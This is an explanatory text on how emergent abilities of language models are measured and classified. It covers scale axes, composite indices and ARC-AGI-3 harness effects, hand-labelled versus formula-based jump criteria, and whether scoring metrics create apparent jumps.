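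Ranking models by compute instead of parameters can even reverse their order. LaMDA's 453-million-parameter model used slightly less compute than the 262-million one because it was trained on 150 billion tokens and the smaller model on 264 billion. Such cases are rare in the model families of that period. Wei and colleagues plotted their curves against both measures and got similar shapes, which they attributed to compute and parameters growing roughly in proportion. The amount of training data would be a poor axis for these families. The GPT-3 models, for example, were all trained on the same number of tokens, so their results would form a vertical line.

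Compute combines parameters and data in one number, and it is usually the best measure of scale within a single model family. It doesn't reflect how well the developer used it. Two developers using the same amount of compute can produce models with different capabilities if one has cleaner data or a better design.

Pre-training loss is a more direct measure of what the model learned. Researchers often report it as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Wei and colleagues plotted MMLU scores for Gopher and Chinchilla against perplexity on WikiText103, a collection of Wikipedia text. The curves looked much like those plotted against compute, because perplexity and compute were closely correlated in these models.

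OPT allowed a better test because its six sizes share training data and a tokenizer, and checkpoints of different sizes can have equal perplexity. Xia and colleagues tested these checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench and found that perplexity predicted few-shot performance better than model size or compute did. A small model late in training and a large one early on behaved alike if their perplexities matched, and models of different sizes seemed to learn the same things in the same order. This is good evidence for using loss as the measure of scale within one model family. Du and colleagues, who define emergence by loss, also use this measure.

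The case for using perplexity as the measure of scale is weaker across model families, because perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens and how closely the test text resembles its training data. Wei and colleagues warn that a model that retrieves information from an external database may reach a low perplexity with little compute. Falling perplexity can also reflect skills unrelated to the task. In Xia and colleagues' tests, larger models had lower perplexity even on sequences of random tokens, and on both right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

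Plotting results against loss instead of compute doesn't add any models. If loss falls by 11% with each tenfold increase in compute, Chinchilla's 66-fold gap in compute becomes a fall in loss of about 19%. There are still no measurements within that gap, even though it looks much smaller.

Release date is the only measure available for almost every model. It suits questions about how fast the abilities of released models are changing, which policymakers often want to know. It is a poor measure of scale, because a year of progress combines bigger models with new data, training methods and software. Release dates also depend on when companies decide to publish.

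### When developers do not disclose size

The compiler cannot choose among these axes for most leading models of 2025 and 2026, because the developers do not publish parameter counts, training tokens or compute. Without N and D, compute cannot be estimated as 6ND either. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) thought the model looked like a real advance but was disappointed that outsiders knew so little about how it works.

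Even if developers disclosed the sizes of their commercial models, comparing successive releases would not isolate the effect of scale. The GPT-3 models shared a training recipe, so differences in their scores came mostly from differences in size. Successive commercial releases also differ in how they are trained. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so at least three things changed. If Astra can do a task that an earlier OpenAI model could not, nobody outside the company can say how much of the gain came from scale. New releases may also come with tools, such as the ability to run code, and with settings for how long the model reasons before it answers.

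Developers could supply some of the missing information without revealing their models' size. Zvi's newsletter *AI #196* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had published how its pre-training perplexity had improved over time. OpenAI called on others to do the same and proposed the figure as a way to pace AI development. If they did, each developer's models could be plotted against loss. Comparing developers would require a common test text and loss measured per character instead of per token. Even then, the figure would leave out gains from reinforcement learning after pre-training.

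Another substitute is a composite score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and steepness a for each benchmark, so that the expected score is close to 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. Because the sets of benchmarks used for different models overlap, Epoch can place two models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

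In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch scored GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8 on its index and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167. Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and that progress had been roughly 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that by November, OpenAI's updated GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on the index.

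The index can rise steadily while scores on single benchmarks rise steeply. For a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a steepness of 0.4, the formula gives a model at 150 a score of 2% and a model at 167 a score of 94%. The benchmark would go from nearly unsolved to nearly solved in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, without any break in the index's trend.

The ECI can therefore stand in for scale when the question is whether a task improved faster than other tasks. It cannot replace compute in an argument about causes, because it measures what models can do, not what went into training them. It also introduces some circularity if the task on the vertical axis is one of the benchmarks in the index, since the curve then partly compares the task with itself.

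### One benchmark and two kinds of software

The results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much can change between releases besides the model. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced this benchmark in March 2026 in its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve every game. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public to see how many actions people need.

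The Decoder reported that every leading AI model scored below 1% at the launch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 0.50% in the paper's April revision. The blogger ddxgz cites ARC Prize scores for two newer models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. On 24 July, ARC Prize reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, which OpenAI blamed on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. According to The Decoder, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run on OpenAI's own harness with two settings enabled. One kept the reasoning between moves, and the other summarised old material when the conversation grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a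 game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. ARC Prize replied that it avoided provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize published results for both approaches. In its Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, much as OpenAI's own harness had done. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score for each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

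| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from runs that differ in both effort and harness. The adapter adds 36 points at "max" effort and 80 at "low". On the Standard harness, the score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on effort, but more effort doesn't always raise it, since the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the adapter, effort makes hardly any difference. All 12 results come from the same model on the same day, so a compiler could report a score as low as 17.5% or as high as 99.9% for "GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3".

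This confusion did occur. OpenAI's announcement gave only the 99.9% figure. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including the outlet's own launch story, then compared it with the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points rather than 92.

The adapter's score is valid. ARC Prize regards one harness as measuring how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the other as measuring how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The second measure is closer to how customers use a model. The adapter runs were also faster and used about half as many tokens on the games solved with both harnesses. But in a list of jumps, an earlier score from one harness and a later score from the other do not belong on the same curve.

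Even on the Standard harness, the curve's shape depends on which models it joins. The best scores at each date are 0.50%, 30.16% and 62.7%, but they come from two companies' models. OpenAI's models went from 0.43% to 7.8% to 62.7%, while Anthropic's went from 0.18% with Claude Opus 4.7 to 30.16% with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's first rise looks more sudden than OpenAI's, but without the models' sizes we can't tell whether it was also a larger step in scale. The comparison between companies is also uncertain. The Decoder notes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older type of interface that lacked some features.

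Scores have since risen further. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the small technology site Paktechstan, covers results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the Standard harness and 100% with an adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%. If the compiler of a list accepts adapters, the first model to score above 95% would be GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. None of these models has reached 95% on the Standard harness.

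## Deciding which curves count as jumps

After plotting the scores, whoever is compiling the list has to decide which curves count as jumps. Some cases are obvious, but many curves rise only a little or dip on the way up, and two careful people could label them differently. Researchers have sorted curves both by eye and with formulas, and the two methods sometimes give different results.

### Sorting 210 tasks by hand

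Wei and colleagues judged the curves by eye. Two of them sorted the 210 BIG-Bench tasks into 67 emergent, 58 smoothly increasing, 45 flat (no model beat chance) and 40 other.

The share of tasks that count as jumps depends on which tasks are included. It is 32% of all tasks (67 of 210), 39% without the 40 "other" tasks that Wei and colleagues left out of their chart of task types (67 of 170), and 54% of the tasks labelled either emergent or smoothly increasing (67 of 125). The 32% figure is the safest to quote for BIG-Bench as a whole, because most of the 40 "other" tasks had usable curves that weren't jumps. Leaving out only the six tasks without usable results gives 33%.

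Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is potentially subjective, since it depends on the meaning of "near-random". They argue that any numerical rule would have encoded the same subjective biases. Instead, two co-authors labelled the tasks together and confidently agreed on every task they called emergent. This probably kept out some doubtful curves, but it doesn't show how often two people labelling separately would have disagreed. A numerical cut-off would have been just as subjective, but readers could have seen it and tried a different one. Wei and colleagues did publish the label for every task.

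Word in Context, the test of word meaning, shows the judgement involved. Guessing scores 50%, and GPT-3 scored about 55% on the development set when given several examples instead of one. Wei and colleagues still treat this as a failure. They give two good reasons that are not part of the definition: the gain did not appear to come from scale, and it did not hold up on the official test set.

The labels also mix comparisons within a model family with comparisons between families. A task is "emergent with PaLM" if all the earlier models were near-random and some PaLM model was not. Wei's list of 137 credits three such tasks to PaLM 8B, the smallest PaLM model, so there is no smaller PaLM model at chance to compare it with. The GPT-3 model that failed these tasks had used about eight times as much training compute as PaLM 8B, so the improvement did not come from an increase in scale.

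Closely related tasks can end up in different categories. A test of social bias called "bbq lite json" is listed as smoothly increasing, while "bbq lite" is among the tasks on which models get worse with scale. Arithmetic tasks appear in four categories: five versions of "simple arithmetic" are smooth, "modified arithmetic" is emergent, "multistep arithmetic" is flat, and plain "arithmetic" is under "other". Some of this may reflect real differences in difficulty, but readers can't tell from the labels whether arithmetic is an ability that jumps.

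### Which types of task jump

The people who submitted each BIG-Bench task chose keywords for it, such as "common sense" or "multilingual". Wei and colleagues used these keywords to check whether some types of task are more prone to jumps. For each keyword with at least five tasks, they calculated the percentage of tasks that were emergent, because raw counts would mostly have shown which keywords are common.

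The highest percentages were for analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Only two of these five keywords concern reasoning, and logical and causal reasoning did not stand out, although Wei and colleagues note that one might have expected reasoning tasks to dominate. Arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low percentages, which surprised them because some of the earliest reported jumps were in arithmetic. They concluded that there was no clear trend.

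The data could hardly have supported a stronger conclusion. Most keywords had fewer than 20 tasks, and for a keyword with five tasks, relabelling one changes the percentage by 20 points. Tasks can also have several keywords, so the groups overlap. The five versions of "simple arithmetic" each count as a smooth task, which may partly explain the low figure for arithmetic if they all have that keyword.

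The pattern among flat curves was easier to interpret. Eight of the 13 visual reasoning tasks were flat, which makes sense for models designed to process text. Tasks involving computer code, long inputs or many steps were also often flat. These labels describe only the models available in 2022, and a flat task can become emergent once someone tests a better model.

### Linearity and breakthroughness

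The BIG-Bench team had proposed describing the shape of a curve with two numbers, linearity (L) and breakthroughness (B). Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give formulas that amount to this:

L = I / √(mean of d²)

B = I / √(median of d²)

The models are in order of size, and d is the change in score from one model to the next. I is the difference between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the best score came from a smaller model than the worst. L and B are therefore negative for tasks on which larger models do worse.

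The two formulas differ only in whether they use the mean or the median of the changes. One very large change raises the mean a lot but barely affects the median. B is therefore high when the total rise is large but the typical change is small, as in a jump. Here are three made-up curves, each for five models.

| Curve | Scores | I | L | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean jump | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.60 | 0.58 | 2.0 | 82 |
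| Noisy jump | 0.02, 0.05, 0.01, 0.04, 0.60 | 0.59 | 2.1 | 17 |
| Steady rise | 0.12, 0.24, 0.36, 0.48, 0.60 | 0.48 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

For the clean jump, the changes are 0, 0.01, 0 and 0.57. Their squares are 0, 0.0001, 0 and 0.3249, with a mean of 0.08125. The square root of the mean is 0.285, so L = 0.58 / 0.285 = 2.0. The median of the squares is 0.00005, halfway between 0 and 0.0001. Its square root is 0.0071, so B = 0.58 / 0.0071 = 82.

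In the steady rise, every change is 0.12, so the mean equals the median and both numbers are 0.48 / 0.12 = 4. This is the highest L possible with five models. For a curve that never falls, L lies between √n and n, where n is the number of steps between models, so with four steps it ranges from 2 for a single leap to 4 for a straight line.

Both formulas separate the steady rise from the two jumps, but B is almost five times as high for the clean jump as for the noisy one. Most people would say the two jumps have the same shape, with four models near zero and a fifth at 60%. The difference in B comes entirely from fluctuations of three or four percentage points among models that can't do the task. B divides by the typical change, which is mostly noise in the flat part, so a high B partly means that the failing models failed very consistently. A cut-off of 50 would accept the clean jump and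 reject the noisy one.

Even for the clean jump, B depends on small differences in score. On a test with 100 questions, a score of 0.03 instead of 0.02 is one extra right answer. If the third and fourth models had also scored 0.02, the median would be zero and B would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero. Small test sets therefore make B unreliable. Random variation in training does too. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues got curves with high B from some random starting points and curves with high L from others.

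Another problem is that neither formula includes the chance level or requires a large rise. Scores of 0.250, 0.250, 0.251, 0.251 and 0.308 on a four-option test also give a B of 82, although the best model is less than 6 points above guessing. B can also be too low when a rise is spread over two steps. Scores of 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.30 and 0.60 give a B of only 3.0, which is lower than for the steady rise, because two of the four changes are large and raise the median.

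The formulas also use the order of the models but not the distance between them. Suppose a score rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute across the four Chinchilla models, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Evenly spaced models would give L and B of 3. With Chinchilla's actual spacing, L is 2.5 and B is 5.4, because the last step covers six doublings. For a family with only three models, such as PaLM, B always equals L and so adds no information, because there are only two changes and the median of two numbers is their mean.

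The formula and the hand labels sometimes disagree. Berti and colleagues report that the BIG-Bench team found high breakthroughness in tasks such as figure-of-speech detection, modified arithmetic and identifying chemical elements. Wei and colleagues label the first two as emergent but the third, "periodic elements", as smoothly increasing. The models may have already scored above chance on that task before the sharp rise, since only the hand labels require a near-random start. The disagreement could also arise because different models were tested.

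### Using both methods

For their study of OPT checkpoints, Xia and colleagues wanted one group of tasks that improve steadily and another group that jump. They started with 74 multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, each with fewer than 1,000 questions, and calculated L and B from the scores of the finished models. They found that the two measures were "not sufficient" to identify the patterns, so they also checked the curves by hand. They ended up with 12 linear tasks and six breakthrough tasks, and left out the other 56.

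This was sensible for their purpose, because they needed clear examples of each pattern and it did not matter if they missed some. But six out of 74 is not an estimate of how common jumps are, and nobody else can repeat the selection exactly without published cut-offs.

Their results also show that whether a curve counts as a jump depends on which points it includes. The six breakthrough tasks improved suddenly when Xia and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. When they added checkpoints saved during training, accuracy fluctuated a lot but grew gradually overall. Accuracy rose most after validation perplexity fell below 8, which is also when the 30-billion and 175-billion-parameter models began to separate right answers from wrong ones. A compiler who would list these six tasks based on finished models alone might leave them out after seeing the checkpoints.

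### More categories, and the same task in two of them

A more recent classification has six categories. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted scores against loss for 46 tasks, using results that Gadre and colleagues had published. They called a task predictable if its curve was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Eighteen tasks (39%) were predictable. The other 28 were inverse (getting worse), nonmonotonic (changing direction), noisy, trendless or breakthrough.

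These categories are more informative than a large "other" group. Lourie and colleagues call a task "breakthrough" if its scores fit an S-shaped curve better than a straight line. This differs from "emergent" in the 2022 paper, because an S-curve can be gradual and doesn't have to start at chance. Someone who has seen only the lower part of an S-curve can't easily tell how high it will go or when it will turn upward. The 28 irregular tasks are therefore evidence that extrapolation often fails, but not that 61% of tasks jump.

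Lourie and colleagues also checked whether a task keeps its category when other researchers test it. Ten tasks appeared in both Gadre and colleagues' data and a study by Magnusson and colleagues, and for three of them the trend differed noticeably between the two.

- CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean trend in Magnusson and colleagues' results. Gadre and colleagues had used a version with fewer answer choices, which also changes the chance level.
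- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in Magnusson and colleagues' results because their models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend was visible over Gadre and colleagues' wider range.
- MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the amount of noise and the shape of the curve differed greatly.

The two studies also differed in model design, prompts and question format, so it isn't always clear which difference mattered. Lourie and colleagues caution that they relied on existing data from two projects, which could share biases. Still, three out of ten is a lot for a change of set-up that few lists would record. A label such as "nonmonotonic" or "emergent" applies to a task as tested in a particular way on particular models.

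### TruthfulQA and arithmetic

The 2022 paper labels TruthfulQA emergent in one part and uncorrelated with scale in another. The first label is based on Gopher's curve, and the second, from the BIG-Bench categories, is based on the curves of GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM. GPT-3 makes a poor baseline on the original test because the test's creators selected the questions adversarially against GPT-3 models, which is part of the reason even the largest GPT-3 did not beat chance.

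The double classification also affects the analysis by task type. Truthfulness was one of the five keywords with the highest share of emergent tasks, but the calculation left out the 40 "other" tasks, including the BIG-Bench version of TruthfulQA. Leaving out tasks that don't fit a pattern makes the pattern look more common.

The "arithmetic" task emerged at 1 billion parameters, but it didn't fit any of the categories of emergent tasks, which covered only PaLM and the largest sizes of GPT-3 and LaMDA. Adding it would hardly change the total (68 of 210 instead of 67), but leaving it out in effect sets an unwritten minimum size. The definition has no such minimum, so an ability that is absent at 100 million parameters and present at 1 billion fits it as well as one that appears at 100 billion. If compilers leave out early jumps, their lists will make jumps seem to happen mainly in very large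 models.

### A different rule for techniques

Wei and colleagues count a technique's curve as a jump if the technique gives no benefit over the same model without it until the model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, beats ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOPs or more. Instruction finetuning hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones.

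Under this rule, a technique can count as emergent even if its benefit grows steadily. Suppose a technique changes the score by −4, −2, 0, +2 and +4 points in five successive models. The trend is steady, with L and B both equal to 4, but the technique counts as emergent in the fourth model because that is the first one it helps. Any technique that lowers the score by a fixed amount and raises it by an amount that grows with scale will start to help at some point.

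The rule also has no minimum model size, so it admits scratchpad training (writing out the steps of eight-digit addition), which is listed at 40 million parameters. The BIG-Bench arithmetic task was "emergent" at 25 times that size but didn't make the list of 67.

The rule for techniques is reasonable for someone who wants to know when a method becomes worth using. It also explains why small-scale experiments can lead researchers to abandon a method that would work in a bigger model. But a technique that becomes useful at some size is weaker evidence of sudden change than a task on which the score jumps from chance level. Because these are different phenomena, the 12 techniques among the 137 entries should have a separate total.

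### What to fix in advance

It is better to set the criterion before looking at the curves, because a compiler who sets it afterwards can choose limits that let in favourite examples, even without meaning to. A simple rule might count a task as showing a jump if at least two smaller models in one family score no more than 5 points above chance and the next larger model in that family scores at least 15 points above chance.

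If chance is zero, the clean and noisy jumps in the table above both pass this rule, and the steady rise fails. The two-step rise passes at its fourth model, despite its low B. The rise from 25.0% to 30.8% fails, despite its high B. TruthfulQA passes for Gopher, where the largest model was more than 20 points above random. The 17 BIG-Bench tasks that Wei credits to PaLM 8B and PaLM 62B fail, because neither model has two smaller models in its family. Their jumps may be real, but three PaLM sizes are too few to show it. The limits of 5 and 15 points are arbitrary, so a careful compiler would also report how many tasks pass with other limits, such as 3 and 10.

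The chance level has to match the scoring rule. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues illustrate this with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options (lower is better). On four-option questions with evenly distributed right answers, a model that always puts all its probability on the same option averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so Du and colleagues argue that only scores below 0.75 should count as improvement. A compiler who used 1.5 as the chance level would count a model as improving when it had only become less confident in its guesses.

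The criterion should also name the version of the task, the prompt and the number of worked examples, and set a minimum number of questions. Wei and colleagues excluded three BIG-Bench tasks for having too few examples but labelled "logical args" emergent, although it has only 32. Curves that fall before they rise also need a rule, because scoring below chance is not near-random performance in the same sense as guessing. For techniques, the compiler could require a minimum gain over the baseline and a minimum change from the next-smaller model, so that a gain that rises slowly from negative to positive doesn't count.

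At least two people should apply the criterion separately, and the list should report how often they agreed before they discussed their differences. It should include every curve they judged, even the rejected and unclear ones, so that readers can calculate what share were jumps. It should also state how many times more compute the first model above chance used than the last model at chance, to show which entries depend on a wide gap like Chinchilla's.

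## Checking whether the scoring method produced the jump

A curve that meets a strict criterion may still get its shape from the scoring method. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported jumps come from the choice of metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score, and that the models improve steadily. Someone compiling a list can check individual entries for this by scoring the same answers with a different metric.

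### One wrong token spoils the answer

The argument starts from the observation that loss falls smoothly as the models in a family get bigger. If a model gives the right token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so p rises smoothly as the loss falls. Exact match gives credit for a five-token answer only if all five tokens are right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the probability of that is p⁵.

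| Probability of each token being right (p) | Expected wrong tokens out of five | Exact match (p⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |

Each model after the first makes one fewer mistake per answer than the model in the row above. The exact-match score rises by 3 points, then 14, then 42. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the ability appears at the third or fourth model.

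Schaeffer and colleagues call exact match a nonlinear metric and compare it with token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. If the answer has the right length, this distance is close to the number of wrong tokens (the middle column), which falls linearly as p rises.

They concede that the independence assumption is false. When a model adds two numbers, for example, one forgotten carry can make several digits wrong. When mistakes cluster like this, the share of entirely correct answers is higher than p⁵ and rises less abruptly.

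If loss follows a power law in the number of parameters N, then p = exp(−aN⁻ᵇ), and the exact-match score for an answer of n tokens is exp(−naN⁻ᵇ). Because n only multiplies the constant a, a longer answer moves the curve to the right without making it steeper when N is plotted on a logarithmic axis. If b is 0.5, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to do as well on five-token answers as on one-token answers. Long answers seem to produce jumps because most of the tested models then score near zero, and only the largest is on the rising part of the curve.

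### Arithmetic with GPT-3

The formula never gives a score of exactly zero, but published curves often include zero scores. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to poor resolution. A test with 100 questions cannot show a score between 0 and 1%. If a model's true accuracy is 0.243%, as in the first row of the table, the chance that it gets all 100 questions wrong is (1 − 0.00243)¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. With 1,000 questions, the chance of a zero falls to 9%.

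Schaeffer and colleagues tested both parts of the argument on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which outsiders could then use in four sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models saw two worked examples, then multiplied two-digit numbers or added four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match scores jumped as model size increased, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance. They then generated more questions and found that every model, even the smallest, scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

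This is good evidence that the small models were making progress that exact match did not detect. The evidence that the progress was smooth is weaker, because neither scoring rule can show what happens between the largest model and the next largest, which has 1/26 as many parameters.

Partial credit can also reward skills other than the one being tested. A model that answers an addition problem with any four digits will get some of them right by luck, so its edit distance will be lower than that of a model that replies with a sentence. Part of the early improvement may therefore come from learning the format of an answer rather than how to add.

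### Measuring success rates near zero

It is easy to write more addition problems, but many tests have a fixed set of questions. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for these tests, called PassUntil, which asks the model the same question many times. It draws random answers until r of them are right, where r is usually 1 or 2. The estimated success rate is r/K, where K is the number of draws. With r = 1, a model that first succeeds on its 20,000th attempt gets 0.005%. Hu, Liu and colleagues cap K, for example at 100,000, so that the test doesn't run forever.

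Hu and colleagues first tried repeated sampling with four small open models on two BIG-Bench tasks, guessing a film from emoji (an entry on Wei's list) and answering questions about dates. With up to 10,000 samples per question, the models produced at least one right answer to most questions. In later experiments, Hu and colleagues removed film titles that are common words, such as "It", because a model could produce them by chance.

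They then trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The smaller models sometimes succeeded only about once in 100,000 attempts, but the success rate rose steadily with model size. This fits the formula in the previous section. If the success rate is exp(−cN⁻ᵇ), then plotting log(−log(success rate)) against log N gives a straight line. On a code-writing test, the line was straight enough to forecast the largest model's score.

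The method works only where random guessing scores zero, so it can't be used for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small gains. The estimate r/K is also too high on average when r is small, because a lucky early success raises it so much. For a true success rate of 0.1%, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate of about 0.7%, and stopping at the second gives about 0.2%.

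Hu and colleagues agree with Schaeffer and colleagues that low resolution hides progress, but they object to switching metrics. If exact match is the score people care about, a smooth curve for some other score does not explain why exact match rises when it does. They also found tasks on which the success rate rose smoothly but at an accelerating pace, faster than the formula allows. They call this "accelerated emergence". Neither low resolution nor the length of the answer fully accounts for these curves. Hu and colleagues rejected multi-step reasoning as the cause and tentatively favour an explanation based on multiple circuits inside the network.

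### Loss and partial credit

Wei and colleagues had already examined the role of scoring in 2022. On all six BIG-Bench tasks that they considered emergent for LaMDA, including the arithmetic test, loss improved among models trained with up to about 10²² FLOPs, even though those models' scores were close to random. Three of the tasks require a written answer, and the other three are multiple choice.

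This supports Schaeffer and colleagues, but two details of the analysis fit their argument less well. On the three written tasks (modified arithmetic, unscrambling words and transliterating phonetic symbols), the loss curve had an "elbow" where the score jumped. If exact match were merely distorting a steady improvement, the loss curve should have no bend there. The elbow suggests that the model's rate of improvement changed there too, although three curves from one model family are weak evidence.

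On the multiple-choice tasks, loss fell for both the right and the wrong options as models grew. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models produce fewer extreme probabilities, so they less often assign a very low probability to any option. The losses for right and wrong options diverged only at a certain scale, where accuracy also rose substantially. A falling loss on the right answer therefore does not prove that a model is learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

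Wei and colleagues also rescored three written tasks with every metric that BIG-Bench provided for them. These included BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap with reference answers, and BLEURT, a trained model that rates similarity. Performance on all three tasks still jumped under every metric, and they concluded that the lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and ROUGE are also sharp metrics. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words. If each word is right independently with probability p, these shares are roughly p, p², p³ and p⁴, and their geometric mean is p to the power of 2.5. This is less sharp than p⁵ but still far from linear, with the score rising from 5% to 77% as p goes from 0.3 to 0.9. BLEU can also give zero to a perfect answer of three words,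 since it contains no run of four. The version of ROUGE in BIG-Bench can combine matches from several reference answers, which disproportionately helps models that make few mistakes.

This considerably weakens the partial-credit result but doesn't refute it, since the reply does not cover BLEURT. Wei and colleagues also note that all-or-nothing marking of the final answer cannot explain why the quality of the intermediate steps rises suddenly too when models write out their reasoning.

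### Jumps on multiple-choice tests

The p⁵ argument does not apply to the 51 MMLU entries on Wei's list, because multiple-choice questions don't require long answers that a single mistake could make wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues instead attribute these jumps to the way each question's score changes from 0 to 1 as soon as the right option becomes the most probable one.

This does not by itself make a test's average score jump, because different questions can flip at different model sizes. The average could jump if one thing kept models from answering many of the questions correctly. Suppose a small model strongly prefers option A whatever the question. As the models grow, some probability moves to the right options, but A remains the most probable and the score stays at 25%. Once the models know enough to overcome the preference, many questions may flip at about the same size.

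Outsiders could not query LaMDA, PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla at the time, so Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published BIG-Bench results. They calculated breakthroughness, which they call the emergence score, for combinations of task, metric and model family. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In the hand labels from Wei's list, jumps appeared under only four metrics, and two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps.

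The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results uses those two metrics. If most tasks use them, they would account for most of the jumps even if the choice of metric made no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores one task with several metrics, and that jumps did not appear under the others. They also warn that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, some will look like jumps by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their figures (at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 families) multiply to only about 88,000.

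"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the effect of the metric on LaMDA because BIG-Bench includes that model's outputs. The paper selected tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under multiple-choice grading. The jumps disappeared when the same tasks were rescored with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities that the model gives to the options.

Du and colleagues dispute this result in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* because they count a score as an improvement only if it is better than that of uniform guessing. The four LaMDA tasks have two, two, four and five options. From the plotted values, they suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the score by the number of options. If so, uniform guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16, and only the largest LaMDA model would do better. The smooth part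 of the curve would then show no growing ability to pick the right option. This reading depends on whether the scores were in fact divided this way, but they should be compared with uniform guessing either way.

Du and colleagues also trained their own models, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. The 12 test sets, half in English and half in Chinese, covered general knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension, pronouns, exams and maths. When they plotted scores against pre-training loss, the results for all three model sizes fell on the same curve.

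Scores improved from the start on eight of the test sets, but on the other four they rose above chance only after the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a collection of Chinese exams), GSM8K (a set of maths word problems) and the Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens each. All 28 stayed close to chance on the same four test sets.

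To test whether the threshold came from the scoring, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The probability of the right option began to improve only once the loss had passed the threshold. If a preference for one option had been hiding steady progress, this probability should have risen gradually before then. The Brier score did improve earlier, but it did not beat uniform guessing until the loss passed the threshold.

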